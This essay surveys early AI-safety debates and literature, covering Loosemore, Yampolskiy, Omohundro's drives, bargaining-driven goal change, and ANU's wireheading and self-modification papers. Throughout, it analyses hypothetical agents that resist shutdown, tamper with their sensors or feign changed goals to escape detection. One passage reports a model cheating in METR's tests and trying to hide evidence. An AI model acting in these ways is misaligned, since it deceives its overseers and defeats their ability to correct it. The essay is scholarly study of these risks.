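Loosemore (2014), then at Wells College in New York State, denied in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the drip machine could exist. He accused researchers at MIRI and FHI of inventing or publicising terrors based on a few questionable concepts. His targets included Omohundro's account of AI drives, Yudkowsky's smiley faces, and a MIRI question-and-answer page in which a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people to be happy "sitting quietly in jars" than to build them a utopia. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person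 who suggested this.

Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable must know that its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts may not fit the world, its probabilities contain errors, it has to cut its searches short, and changes to its reasoning methods may have unexpected effects. Yet the machine in the story treats its conclusion as beyond question and goes ahead with the dopamine drip, even when the people it is supposed to help tell it that this is a mistake. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought that no coherent intelligence could both know that it is fallible and behave as if it were not.

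He blamed the doctrine on a design he called canonical logical AI, which reasons with symbols that have clear meanings and follows explicit goals using a utility function. His alternative, swarm relaxation, consists of many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its values would be spread over the whole system and would take account of context, so no single badly worded goal could ruin it. He counted the roughly seven billion human beings as working examples of general intelligence of the second type, and found no examples of the first.

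MIRI's side answered that understanding an intention is different from being motivated by it. Yudkowsky had made this point in a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes. He argued that people imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code, sees what the programmer meant and corrects the mistake, but the code is all there is. One reader of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of the essay that Loosemore posted on LessWrong, argued that the machine's code contains no errors and that it has no good intentions that went astray, because wanting to make people happy is "completely distinct" from doing what is good.

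I think this reply succeeds, because Loosemore confuses two kinds of mistake. The machine might be wrong about whether the drip maximises pleasure, and it can take that into account without contradiction. If it is 90 per cent sure the drip will work and expects nothing if it fails, the drip is worth 0.9, still well above 0.6. The engineers' protest is evidence of the other kind of mistake, that they wrote down the wrong goal. Their protest does not change the machine's estimate of how much pleasure the drip produces, so a machine whose only goal is to maximise pleasure has no reason to reconsider.

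The protest would matter to a machine whose goal was to bring about whatever its engineers had meant by happiness, because their objection would be strong evidence that the dopamine drip does not achieve that goal. Loosemore's intuition therefore describes a machine worth building, but engineers would have to give it that goal, because intelligence alone does not produce it.

Loosemore's argument about checking was stronger. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that compares the machine's plans with the programmers' intentions, and had warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anybody before checking. It would not, if checking is a rule that no gain can outweigh. Yudkowsky's warning applies to a machine that treats approval as a quantity to increase. Even with a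 strict rule, the machine would have a motive to influence the programmers' answer by any means they had not thought to classify as an action.

Loosemore ended with an optimistic prediction that a badly designed logical machine would recognise the contradiction in itself and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system, with its checking code in the safest place it could find. In the original abstract, he wrote that the machine would make itself "safe", but he softened this to "(probably) safer" in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The prediction conflicts with Hibbard's proof that an agent judges each change by the utility function it already has. By that standard, a new design that gives up the drip loses 0.4. The machine would repair itself only if it already preferred coherence, or its engineers' approval, to pleasure.

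Since 2014, AI has moved away from the design that Loosemore criticised. The leading systems are neural networks whose individual elements have no clear meaning, which makes them more like his swarms than his logical machines, although they do not work by relaxation. This has not made them safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated in METR's tests, sometimes tried to have evidence of its misbehaviour concealed, which implies that it had some idea people would object.

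Philosophers have since taken up both sides of the dispute. Müller and Cannon (2021), who share some of Loosemore's suspicion, argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. If both premises use the same sense, at least one is false. But they accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so their conclusion is less reassuring than Loosemore's.

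Leonard Dung defends the other side in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He rejects the idea that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other so closely that a superintelligence would have to be good. He also rejects the argument that there are objective moral facts and anyone who grasps them must be motivated to act on them. In a summary with the same title, he predicts that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. He gives tentative reasons to expect this of systems trained by methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning.

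### Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser on implanted values

Yampolskiy doubted that a machine would keep the right goal even if engineers gave it one, so that it valued lives that people choose for themselves and gave the drip a score of 0.1. He told MIRI that very intelligent people treat the constraints society placed in their minds as biases and learn to remove them. He noted that the LessWrong community and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI, existed to remove biases from people, and asked why a superintelligent machine would not remove its "soft spot for humans" too.

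Muehlhauser answered that rationality is relative to an agent's goals, so a goal can be irrational only as a means to some other goal. If the machine values human flourishing for its own sake, there is no other goal by which to judge that value irrational. If it values flourishing as a means, it will drop the value when it finds a better means. The drip machine that cooperates while it is weak is an example of the second case, since it stops considering people as soon as it no longer needs their help.

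Yampolskiy then offered a counterexample. Many people learn from early childhood to serve God as a final goal, and some of them give it up as they mature. He concluded that humans, the only intelligent machines we know, are extremely likely to abandon their programmed friendliness when they encounter certain new information. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, agreed that many general intelligences would behave this way. He thought humans abandon their goals because they are not rational agents and have "spaghetti code" for minds, and that an AI structured as a rational agent would not.

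The religious example is weaker than either of them allowed. People who stop serving God have often stopped believing that God exists, so their beliefs about the world have changed and their old goal no longer refers to anything. A friendly machine would have to discover that there are no people to be in the same position. The ontological crisis described in Yampolskiy's survey is a subtler and more worrying version, because a better physics than ours might leave "person" or "flourishing" without a definite meaning.

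Muehlhauser invoked the orthogonality thesis to argue that a powerful machine with good goals is possible, though he conceded that such a machine may be very hard to identify. The thesis does not settle whether intelligence brings benevolence or erodes it, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not whether an agent will keep the goal it starts with. Muehlhauser argued separately that an agent will keep its goal because it judges any change of goal by its present one. He admitted exceptions, since even rational agents will sometimes change their final values. Yampolskiy took this to mean that a friendly AI may decide to be unfriendly, in which case he and Muehlhauser were "in complete agreement". Muehlhauser replied that researchers might learn which situations cause such changes and prevent them, but that they did not know this yet.

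### Goals that change through bargaining

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe one class of such situations in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). James Miller is an economist at Smith College, and Olle Häggström is a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They accept that a rational agent judges a new goal by its current one and will normally keep the current one, an argument that Yampolskiy had doubted in the MIRI interview. They add that other agents may react to what the agent's goal is.

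An agent has a reason to change its goal, and not just its behaviour, if others can at least partly observe the goal, if it cares how they treat it, and if the change leads to better results by the standard of its old goal. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you value unless you really change what you want. Behaving differently would not help, because he can see your goals.

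The drip machine might be in this position before it becomes powerful. If its engineers can see that it values only pleasure, they will switch it off, and it gets 0. A promise to respect their wishes won't reassure them, because they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give real weight to what people want. The engineers then let it run, and it gets 0.6 by its old utility function. It no longer wants to impose the drip when it later becomes strong enough to do so.

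This improves on Waser's argument, since the machine stays benevolent once it is no longer weak. But it is fragile, because the machine would serve its old goal better by only pretending to change. In the example, it will pretend whenever it has more than a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They suggest that a machine might also change sincerely after hiding a program that would later restore its old goal, and that the changed machine would then spend resources searching itself for such a program.

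Goals can deteriorate in the same way. In their example, a machine that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and each agrees to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. If war would leave the allies with 40 of each, and surrender would mean 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then their shared standard, which averages the two counts, puts war at 40 and surrender at 50. They surrender, and the first machine ends up hating the only thing it originally wanted, though each step was rational at the time. A friendly machine that bargained with powerful rivals could lose its friendliness in this way without ever regarding its friendliness as a bias. I find this a better reason for Yampolskiy's fear than the one he gave MIRI.

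The first machine could protect itself by refusing any change that is worse by the standard of its original goal. But an ally would trust it less if its old loyalties could override its new ones.

Miller and colleagues distinguish cases by how much competition a machine faces. A machine that dominates its environment, the case that worried Fox and Shulman, has no reason to change its goal, so Bostrom's thesis holds there. One that faces a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. Among many equal machines struggling to survive, each might have to give up almost everything it originally cared about, and they might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. Miller and colleagues conclude that Bostrom's thesis is too strong if it means that any goal can accompany any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not dispute the weaker claim that some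 environment exists for each combination of goal and intelligence, and they say that their analysis does nothing to reduce the risks of AGI.

### Goertzel's attempt to keep goals fixed

Ben Goertzel treated the survival of goals as a matter of design. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed what he called a meta-architecture, a structure that engineers could wrap around many kinds of AGI. It relies on a powerful but narrow AI component to estimate probabilities. He wanted a system that could radically improve its own intelligence and would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". He gave what he described as an informal but careful argument that such a system might keep its initial goals, a more modest standard than the proof Yampolskiy had demanded of self-improving machines.

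Goertzel later stopped treating fixed goals as the only acceptable outcome. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for systems that can change themselves in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen while preserving certain critical features. A metagoal is a goal about the system's other goals, and it can either hold them steady or limit how they change. This approach would suit both Waser, who wanted an unchanging goal above many adaptable ones, and Potapov and Rodionov, whose machine must keep learning values as new people are born.

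In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel complains that people have often discussed what happens to a self-improving machine's values but seldom seriously, with informal arguments that preservation is nearly automatic or nearly impossible, "depending on the arguer". That is fair to Waser and Loosemore, and to Yampolskiy's remarks about bias, but less fair to Hibbard and to Everitt's group at ANU, who proved their results about agents that keep their goals, though only for idealised agents that foresee the consequences of changing themselves.

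## Where the papers appeared and which won prizes

Most people who seriously discussed machines' values between 2010 and 2016 published at the annual AGI conferences, in the AGI community's journal, at two conferences that the philosopher Vincent Müller helped organise, or in a few philosophy journals. Reviewers for some of these outlets read whole papers, while others may have read only abstracts, so publication is stronger evidence of quality for some outlets than for others.

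### The AGI conferences

The AGI conferences attracted researchers who wanted to return to AI's original aim of building a thinking machine, at a time when most of the field was building specialised systems. The 2011 conference, held in Mountain View, California, received 103 submissions, of which 28 became full papers and 26 short ones, according to the editors of the proceedings, Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). Orseau and Ring's two full papers, on self-modification and on delusion, open the volume, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*AGI 2011*, 2011). The conference also accepted a paper by Hibbard on societies of intelligent agents.

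The AGI conference was quick. Its organisers sent out decisions on 23 May 2011, and the meeting began on 3 August (*Accepted Papers*, 2011). That September, Hibbard submitted his paper on model-based utility functions, which was his answer to the delusion box, to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The journal accepted it seven months later, in April 2012, but Hibbard had already posted a version on arXiv, where authors can publish papers without waiting for referees.

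The next conference, AGI-12, met in Oxford in December 2012. Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, report that it accepted 34 of 80 submissions, on condition that each paper "somehow contribute specifically to the development of AGI". This was an odd condition for work on safety, since Yampolskiy's argument that AGI research is unethical could hardly have met it. But Hibbard, who analysed or designed agents, had two papers in the volume, as did Orseau and Ring, who did similar work together.

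The outsiders at AGI-12 were taking part in a conference hosted by FHI, part of the core network, and Bostrom gave one of the keynote lectures. The programme committee of 37 included Hutter, Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute, and three members of Ring's institute, IDSIA. Tor Lattimore, who soon afterwards wrote a paper with Hutter and Orseau, was an additional reviewer. These ties don't show that anyone favoured a friend's paper, and the committee also had members from well outside the circle, including Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

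### Müller's two conferences

Yampolskiy took a different route, through philosophy. Müller (2011), in *Report for “The Reasoner”*, lists his posts as professor of philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and James Martin Fellow at Oxford. He organised the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki that October, where Yampolskiy presented his case for safety engineering. PT-AI's *Call for Papers* (2011) set deadlines of 8 August for abstracts and 31 August for decisions, so the first reviewers had about three weeks to judge the abstracts. The PT-AI organisers congratulated the published authors on passing "two review stages", so reviewers presumably read the full papers later.

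Yampolskiy's paper fills eight pages of the resulting book. Springer published the book in September 2012, 11 months after the conference, although the copyright date is 2013.

Müller and Bostrom then organised AGI-Impacts, a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI that overlapped with the last two days of AGI-12. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), his editorial for the special issue that followed, Müller reports that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. The call for papers, in Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), asked only for abstracts of about 400 to 800 words, so if the organisers kept to it, the reviewers never saw a complete argument.

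Müller, who was by then at FHI, reviewed the complete papers himself and ran them through plagiarism software. Nine of the eleven papers and two keynote talks appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, among them Yampolskiy's survey of wireheading. The journal received the survey on 7 April 2013 and accepted it on 10 June, but did not put it online until April 2014.

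The review missed at least two errors in the survey, the mistaken citation for Eurisko's nightly shutdowns and the confusion about the delusion box. A referee who had worked on the delusion box would probably have caught the second.

Müller asked whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet, and warned that it might look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". His warning covered FHI's own contributions as well as those of the outsiders. The core network ran the issue, but seven of the nine articles had no author on the staff of FHI or MIRI.

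Most of the nine articles in *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, 2014) had few readers on the journal's website. The contents page listed 17,559 views for Omohundro's article by June 2015, more than four-fifths of the total for all nine. Yampolskiy's had 144, and Potapov and Rodionov's had 97. These figures leave out free copies elsewhere. Yampolskiy put his survey on his university page, and Ring did the same with the paper on unreliable memory that Orseau and Ring presented at AGI-12. These copies received no additional review, but people without a library subscription could read them.

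### Journals, symposia and the delays

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* took up the subject when it published Chalmers's article on the singularity in 2010. Yampolskiy's confinement paper was part of the journal's discussion of that article in 2012, which is why it starts from Chalmers's leakproof singularity. Müller thought academics had largely discredited the word "singularity", with the debate around Chalmers as the notable exception. Only one submission to AGI-Impacts had the word in its title.

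*Topoi*, a philosophy journal, published the article by Yampolskiy and Fox in 2013, two years after the conference paper it expands.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American learned society for AI, was another outlet, though only through side events. Loosemore's essay on the dopamine drip came out of its 2014 spring symposia, and Hibbard presented his paper on self-modelling agents at a workshop attached to its 2015 conference. The organisers of these events choose papers separately from the main conference. Hibbard published his book on arXiv without peer review.

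| Work | Outlet | Review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring, self-modification and delusion (two papers) | AGI-11 | Programme committee; 27% of submissions became full papers | Decision May 2011, conference August 2011 |
| Yampolskiy, safety engineering | PT-AI book | Two stages, starting with abstracts | Abstract August 2011, book September 2012 |
| Hibbard, model-based utility functions | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | Journal review | Submitted September 2011, accepted April 2012 |
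| Yampolskiy, confinement | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Contribution to the discussion of Chalmers | Chalmers's article 2010, Yampolskiy's 2012 |
| Hibbard, learning human values; Orseau and Ring, memory and embedded intelligence | AGI-12 | Programme committee; 42.5% acceptance | Deadline July 2012, conference December 2012 |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, safety engineering for AGI | *Topoi* | Journal review | Conference paper October 2011, article 2013 |
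| Yampolskiy, wireheading | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Double-blind for abstracts, editor for full papers | Received April 2013, accepted June 2013, online April 2014 |
| Potapov and Rodionov, empathy | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Double-blind for abstracts, editor for full papers | Abstract August 2012, online April 2014 |

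The conferences were much faster than the special issue. The 2012 AGI conference (AGI-12) set a deadline of 15 July for a meeting in December, five months later, while authors in the special issue waited 19 months from the abstract deadline to publication. AGI-11 and AGI-12 were 16 months apart, so an idea could be discussed at two conferences before the special issue published it.

### Three prizes

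Orseau and Ring's two papers at AGI-11 won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, which awarded $1,000 for the strongest contribution to AGI theory. The citation, on the AGI conference's *Prizes* page, praises the papers as steps towards connecting abstract theory with the practical work of building AGI systems and embedding them in the world. It does not mention danger, although Orseau and Ring argue that most of the agents they consider would stop doing what their designers wanted.

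Tom Everitt, then at Stockholm University, won one of that year's student prizes, which covered travel and registration. Five years later, at ANU, he corrected and extended Hibbard's results on self-modification.

In its 2013 interview with Orseau, MIRI also credits him and Ring with the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea at AGI-12. They shared it with a paper on attention mechanisms by Kristinn Thórisson, managing director of the Icelandic research institute IIIM, and two collaborators. IIIM (2012) announced that this paper had won along with "one other paper". Thórisson had helped to edit the AGI-11 proceedings and sat on the AGI-12 programme committee.

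The judges of the Kurzweil prizes also came from inside the community, at least in 2010. According to the AGI conference's *Kurzweil Prizes* page, the programme committee chairs chose that year's winners with advice from reviewers, and Goertzel, Hutter and the sponsor, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, ratified the choice.

Only the third prize was specifically for work on safety. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for exceptional research on safe architectures or goals for AGI, open to people attending AGI-12 or AGI-Impacts, and gave it to Hibbard for *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. It called the award the Turing Prize, which is unrelated to the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hobson, writing for Hibbard's university, described the prize as an honour from a leader in the study of AI and its effect on the future.

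The Singularity Institute announced the prize and named Hibbard one of its four new research associates in the same newsletter. The prize is therefore good evidence that the Institute valued his work, but weak evidence of what anyone else thought of it. Another of the four new associates was Benja Fallenstein, then a mathematics student in Vienna, whom MIRI hired in 2014.

### Who paid for the work

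The prizes were too small to support research. If the 2012 Kurzweil award was worth $1,000, as in the two previous years, the three prizes totaled at most $3,000. Ordinary jobs paid for most of the research. Orseau worked at AgroParisTech, an engineering school for agriculture and the life sciences, and listed the French agricultural research institute INRA as a second affiliation. Yampolskiy ran a cyber security laboratory at Louisville, and Hibbard had retired.

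The biography of Yampolskiy that MIRI published with its interview lists only one outside grant, a four-year fellowship from the US National Science Foundation's IGERT program for doctoral students. He held it at the University at Buffalo before starting his post in Louisville in 2008, so it funded his training, not his papers on AI safety.

A salary that did not depend on the subject had an advantage, since nobody at AgroParisTech had a stake in whether an agent would use a delusion box. It also left these authors with no money to hire assistants. The core network had little money in its early years too, but it was better placed when large donations arrived. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, including $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom.

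### A book with paying editors

In June 2013, Yampolskiy told a mailing list for futurists that he had started a book, and linked to a crowdfunding campaign for it on Indiegogo. His announcement, *New Book on Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2013), listed ten planned chapters. At least four covered subjects he had already written papers about: wireheading, the singularity paradox, safety engineering and confinement.

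He explained his reasons in the interview with MIRI, which gave the campaign some publicity. He said that most people don't read research papers, but "most people whose opinion matters read books", and that most books on AI discussed only what it would do for us, "not to us". Advance orders would allow a large print run and so reduce the cost of each copy.

Anyone could become an editor of the book for $64. Editors received an early draft to proofread, could suggest changes, and were promised an acknowledgement and a signed hardback. Yampolskiy reported that this option was as popular as ordering a digital copy, and took that as a sign that he was on the right path. Its popularity showed enthusiasm, but people who pay to support a book are unlikely to be its harshest critics, and the editors did not necessarily know the subject.

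The campaign was still attracting sponsors that December, when Yampolskiy (2013) thanked one by name on his blog. *The Exponentially Accelerating Progress in Artificial Intelligence Raises Safety Questions* is the post below that one. Chapman & Hall/CRC, an established scientific publisher, released Yampolskiy (2015), *Artificial Superintelligence*, in June 2015, two years after the announcement. The publisher describes the book as a foundational text for a new science of AI safety engineering.

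Some readers outside the campaign were not persuaded. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, a review on his Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2015) called the book a "strange book" with "some entertainment value" and complained that there were only occasional attempts to separate the important ideas from the jokes. He had hoped for an analysis of which approaches to AI software were most likely to work.

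### The missing machine-learning conferences

The core network published in the same few places as the outsiders. Dewey and Hutter both had papers in the AGI-12 volume. Fallenstein and Soares presented their work on embedded agents at AGI-14, and the ANU papers on wireheading, self-modification and death all appeared at AGI-16.

The outsiders' record in these years includes little from the large machine-learning conferences, such as NIPS and ICML. The closest is the paper on knowledge-seeking agents by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, which MIRI lists for the 2013 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, a respected but specialised meeting. Gordon's first paper on adaptive agents had appeared at ICML in 1998, so the subject was not inherently unwelcome there, but she had working algorithms and could measure how much time they saved.

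There is no sign that the big conferences rejected the outsiders' papers, and the outsiders may never have submitted them. Most of the papers had little to offer reviewers who expected experiments. AIXI cannot run on any computer, and the AGI-Impacts organisers described their subject as a "non-experimental academic field". The AGI conferences made the work possible by accepting the idealised agent as worth studying, but this also meant that the papers did not have to answer a hard question. A mainstream machine learning reviewer would probably have asked whether any system that people could train would behave like the agent in the proofs.

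## What the core network took up and what it did not

The core network was the outsiders' most likely audience, since it published at the same conferences and argued about the same idealised agent. A later paper that resembles an outsider's may have taken the idea from it or reached the idea independently. A citation or a known contact is the minimum evidence of uptake, and the evidence is stronger if the later paper develops the idea, for example by proving a theorem about it. A missing citation is only weak evidence that the idea was not taken up, because authors forget where they met an idea and conference papers have little room for references.

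### Omohundro's drives

The clearest case of uptake is Steve Omohundro's argument about what almost any powerful AI system will try to do. He posted a version on his website in November 2007 (Omohundro, 2007) and published the argument as *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) in the proceedings of AGI-08, the first AGI conference. He also gave a ten-minute talk on it at a workshop after the conference. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), presents the argument in its simplest form.

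He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however the system is built. His example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

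The argument begins with self-improvement. Making the robot's algorithms more efficient helps it in every later game, so it is worth a large effort. Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 games and win half of them. If it skips 100 games to make an improvement that raises its win rate to 60 per cent, it will win 5,940 instead of 5,000.

If a robot slightly altered its own goal, the change would last forever, and the results might be terrible by the standard of its present goal. The robot therefore has a reason to study its own workings before it changes them. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly, because its engineers may have buried them in an algorithm and later versions will need to know what to preserve when they modify themselves.

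Omohundro did not think designers could prevent self-improvement. If they used the operating system to keep the robot away from its own code, the robot would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its code, it might build other agents to run the improved programs, or add a layer of software on top of its code and modify that. Yampolskiy's later survey of defences also dismissed such a revulsion, but did not describe these workarounds.

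The next step comes from economics. By the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $10 for each move to a city it prefers, it loses $30 every time it returns to where it started.

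Competitors and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that someone is exploiting now, but a machine that examines its own design can look for every weakness in advance. Omohundro concluded that self-improving machines would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, provided the repairs did not take too many resources. This condition weakens the conclusion, because a machine with few rivals may find that many of its inconsistencies waste fewer resources than removing them would take.

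Once the robot has an explicit utility function, it will protect that function, because a version of itself with another goal would win fewer games. Omohundro allowed exceptions. An agent's utility might depend on the contents of its own stored utility function, though he doubted anyone would want to build such an agent. The function might also take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it does not expect to use.

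He found an exception suggested by Carl Shulman more interesting. An agent that gains nothing by retaliating cannot credibly threaten to do so. If it rewrites its utility function to value retaliation and lets its rivals see the change, they have a reason to leave it alone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's 2020 paper is about exceptions of this general kind.

The other drives are easier to justify. A robot can't win games once it stops running, so it will try to keep running. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the robot has no reason of its own to care whether it hurts anyone while getting them.

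### From drives to instrumental goals

Shulman's case shows that influence ran in both directions from the start. Omohundro told his audience that he had added to the paper after comments from people in the room, particularly Shulman. Two years later, Shulman wrote his own paper on Omohundro's drives and catastrophic risk, which the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* page lists as a MIRI publication.

Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its best-known form. His 2012 article on the superintelligent will, which cites Omohundro, argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. According to Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, he gave an invited keynote that December at AGI-Impacts, which FHI sponsored.

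By 2018 the argument was a standard part of the field. In their literature review, Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as common instrumental goals. They cite Bostrom and Omohundro together and use Bostrom's label, although Omohundro published the argument four years before Bostrom did.

Hibbard accepted the behaviour but rejected both names for it, since on his account the agent just chooses the actions its utility function favours. Omohundro might have agreed, because he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted" and did not claim that the robot has urges. But the wording affects where designers look for a remedy. "Counteracted" suggests adding a restraint, which the robot would treat as another obstacle, while Hibbard's account directs them to the utility function.

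Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its engineers switch it off. If resisting them means winning 5 fewer games, it resists. If its utility function instead credits it with 1,000 wins whenever the engineers switch it off, resisting leaves it 5 wins worse off, so it lets them. With this change, there is no drive for self-preservation to overcome. Still, Omohundro's term "drive" usefully conveys that nearly every utility function leads to resisting shutdown, so designers who give no thought to the matter should expect it.

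### What the ANU group cited

Marcus Hutter's group is the best test of the outsiders' influence because it used the same mathematics and published on the same problems. The table covers the group's two 2016 papers on wireheading and self-modification and its 2018 literature review.

| Outsider | Everitt and Hutter, wireheading | Everitt and co-authors, self-modification | Everitt and colleagues, literature review |
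|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Goal preservation | Goal preservation, which the paper formalises | Instrumental goals, goal preservation |
| Ring and Orseau together | Self-delusion | Self-delusion, self-modification, environments that can alter the agent | Self-delusion, self-modification, embedded agents |
| Orseau alone or with others | Not cited | Knowledge-seeking agents, exploration | Knowledge-seeking, agents that copy themselves, safe interruption, corrupted rewards |
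| Hibbard | Model-based utility functions | The same article, including its proof that agents keep their goals | The same article |
| Yampolskiy | Not cited | His 2015 book, on wireheading | Survey of responses to catastrophic risk, pathways to dangerous AI, containment, defence of the singularity |
| Waser, Loosemore, Potapov and Rodionov | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |

The group mostly used work by outsiders who had defined an agent in the group's own terms. But it ignored Potapov and Rodionov, even though they had extended Hutter's own agent and tested parts of their proposal. They published in a special issue that had few readers on the journal's website, while Ring, Orseau and Hibbard regularly attended the same AGI conferences as the ANU researchers.

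Yampolskiy appears in the review mainly as a surveyor and classifier of dangers. The review describes his 2014 survey with Kaj Sotala as the last extensive one before its own publication. It does not cite his papers on safety engineering, his survey of wireheading or his first article on confinement, from 2012. For oracles, it cites work from FHI. On containment, it cites the 2017 guidelines he wrote with James Babcock and János Kramár.

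The table can't show how much any of this work mattered. A literature review mentions work for completeness, and a single mention may take only a minute to write. The two 2016 papers are better evidence because their results depend on the work they cite.

### How the ANU papers used the outsiders' work

Everitt and Hutter took their problem from Ring and Orseau and their standard of success from Hibbard. They wanted an agent that learns its goal from rewards but, like Hibbard's agent, gains nothing by falsifying its inputs.

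Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This alone does not help, because an agent that simply maximises what it learns this way behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. They prove this and use a game of chess to show why.

Suppose the agent has two theories of what its designers want. It gives a probability of two-thirds to the theory that losing is worth −1 to them, and one-third to the theory that losing is worth 1. Both theories assign 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second theory fits the evidence. The agent will then be certain that its designers wanted it to lose, which is an easier goal, and will count the loss as worth 1.

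To prevent this, the agent predicts two things for every action: the reward its sensor will report, and the reward it ought to receive given its present beliefs about the utility function. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. If it loses with an honest sensor, both predictions assign a probability of one-third to a reward of 1. If it loses with the rigged sensor, the first probability rises to 1 while the second stays at one-third, so the rule forbids the action. An honest loss is worth −1/3, less than the neutral position, so the agent has no reason to lose.

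Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent gains nothing by manipulating its evidence. The rule enforces a principle from Stuart Armstrong at FHI, that an agent should not expect its own choice of action to shift its beliefs about what is right. They illustrate the principle with the example of looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not, and neither should holding up a picture of milk as you open the door. Their work therefore combines a problem and a standard from outside the core network with a principle from inside it.

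In their worked example, Everitt and Hutter mistakenly say that the rule would also allow a sensor that always reports 0 and one that swaps wins and losses. By their own definition, it allows these only in the neutral position. In the lost position, the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability two-thirds, whereas the second prediction is one-third. The rule is therefore stricter than they suggest, but the error does not affect the proof.

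They also tested the agent in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, always reporting −3 and always reporting 3. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a sensor fixed at 3, which gave it the maximum reward. The new agent followed its rule, which under most settings allowed only states with an honest sensor. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the test checks the arithmetic more than it shows how a learning machine would behave.

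The method also has conditions that a real system might not meet. The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the agent has not tampered with its sensor. To arrange this, the designers need some states in which they know the agent has not tampered. In the toy world, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the agent's beliefs about ten possible utility functions.

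The paper on self-modification, by Everitt and three colleagues, has an even closer connection to the outsiders. It formalises Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their goals, and Everitt and his colleagues thank Orseau for reading a draft. The core network also had a part in it, since the paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local workshops that MIRI supported.

In the model used in "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016), every action has two parts, a move in the world and the policy the agent will follow next. Everitt and his coauthors acknowledge that Orseau and Ring had used nearly the same device, which they called programs, and that Hibbard had used it too, calling it self-modifying policy functions. They also say that all three had discussed an equivalent of the "realistic" agent, which foresees its own changes and judges them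 by its present goals. Their own contribution was to strengthen Hibbard's proof about this agent and to define two faulty agents for comparison.

The paper describes two faulty agents. The "ignorant" agent may damage itself by accident. The "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the goals it will have at that step. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 always. With a discount factor of 0.9, typing the command is worth 10 to a hedonistic agent, however badly it then plays, so it types it. Afterwards, it may care only about preventing anyone from changing it back. The paper calls this worst case a survival agent, Ring and Orseau's name for their agent that values only preserving its code.

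The agent that Anja Heinisch preferred in 2012 was much like the hedonistic agent. The ANU paper does not cite her, but its formal result confirmed the objection that one of her readers had raised four years earlier.

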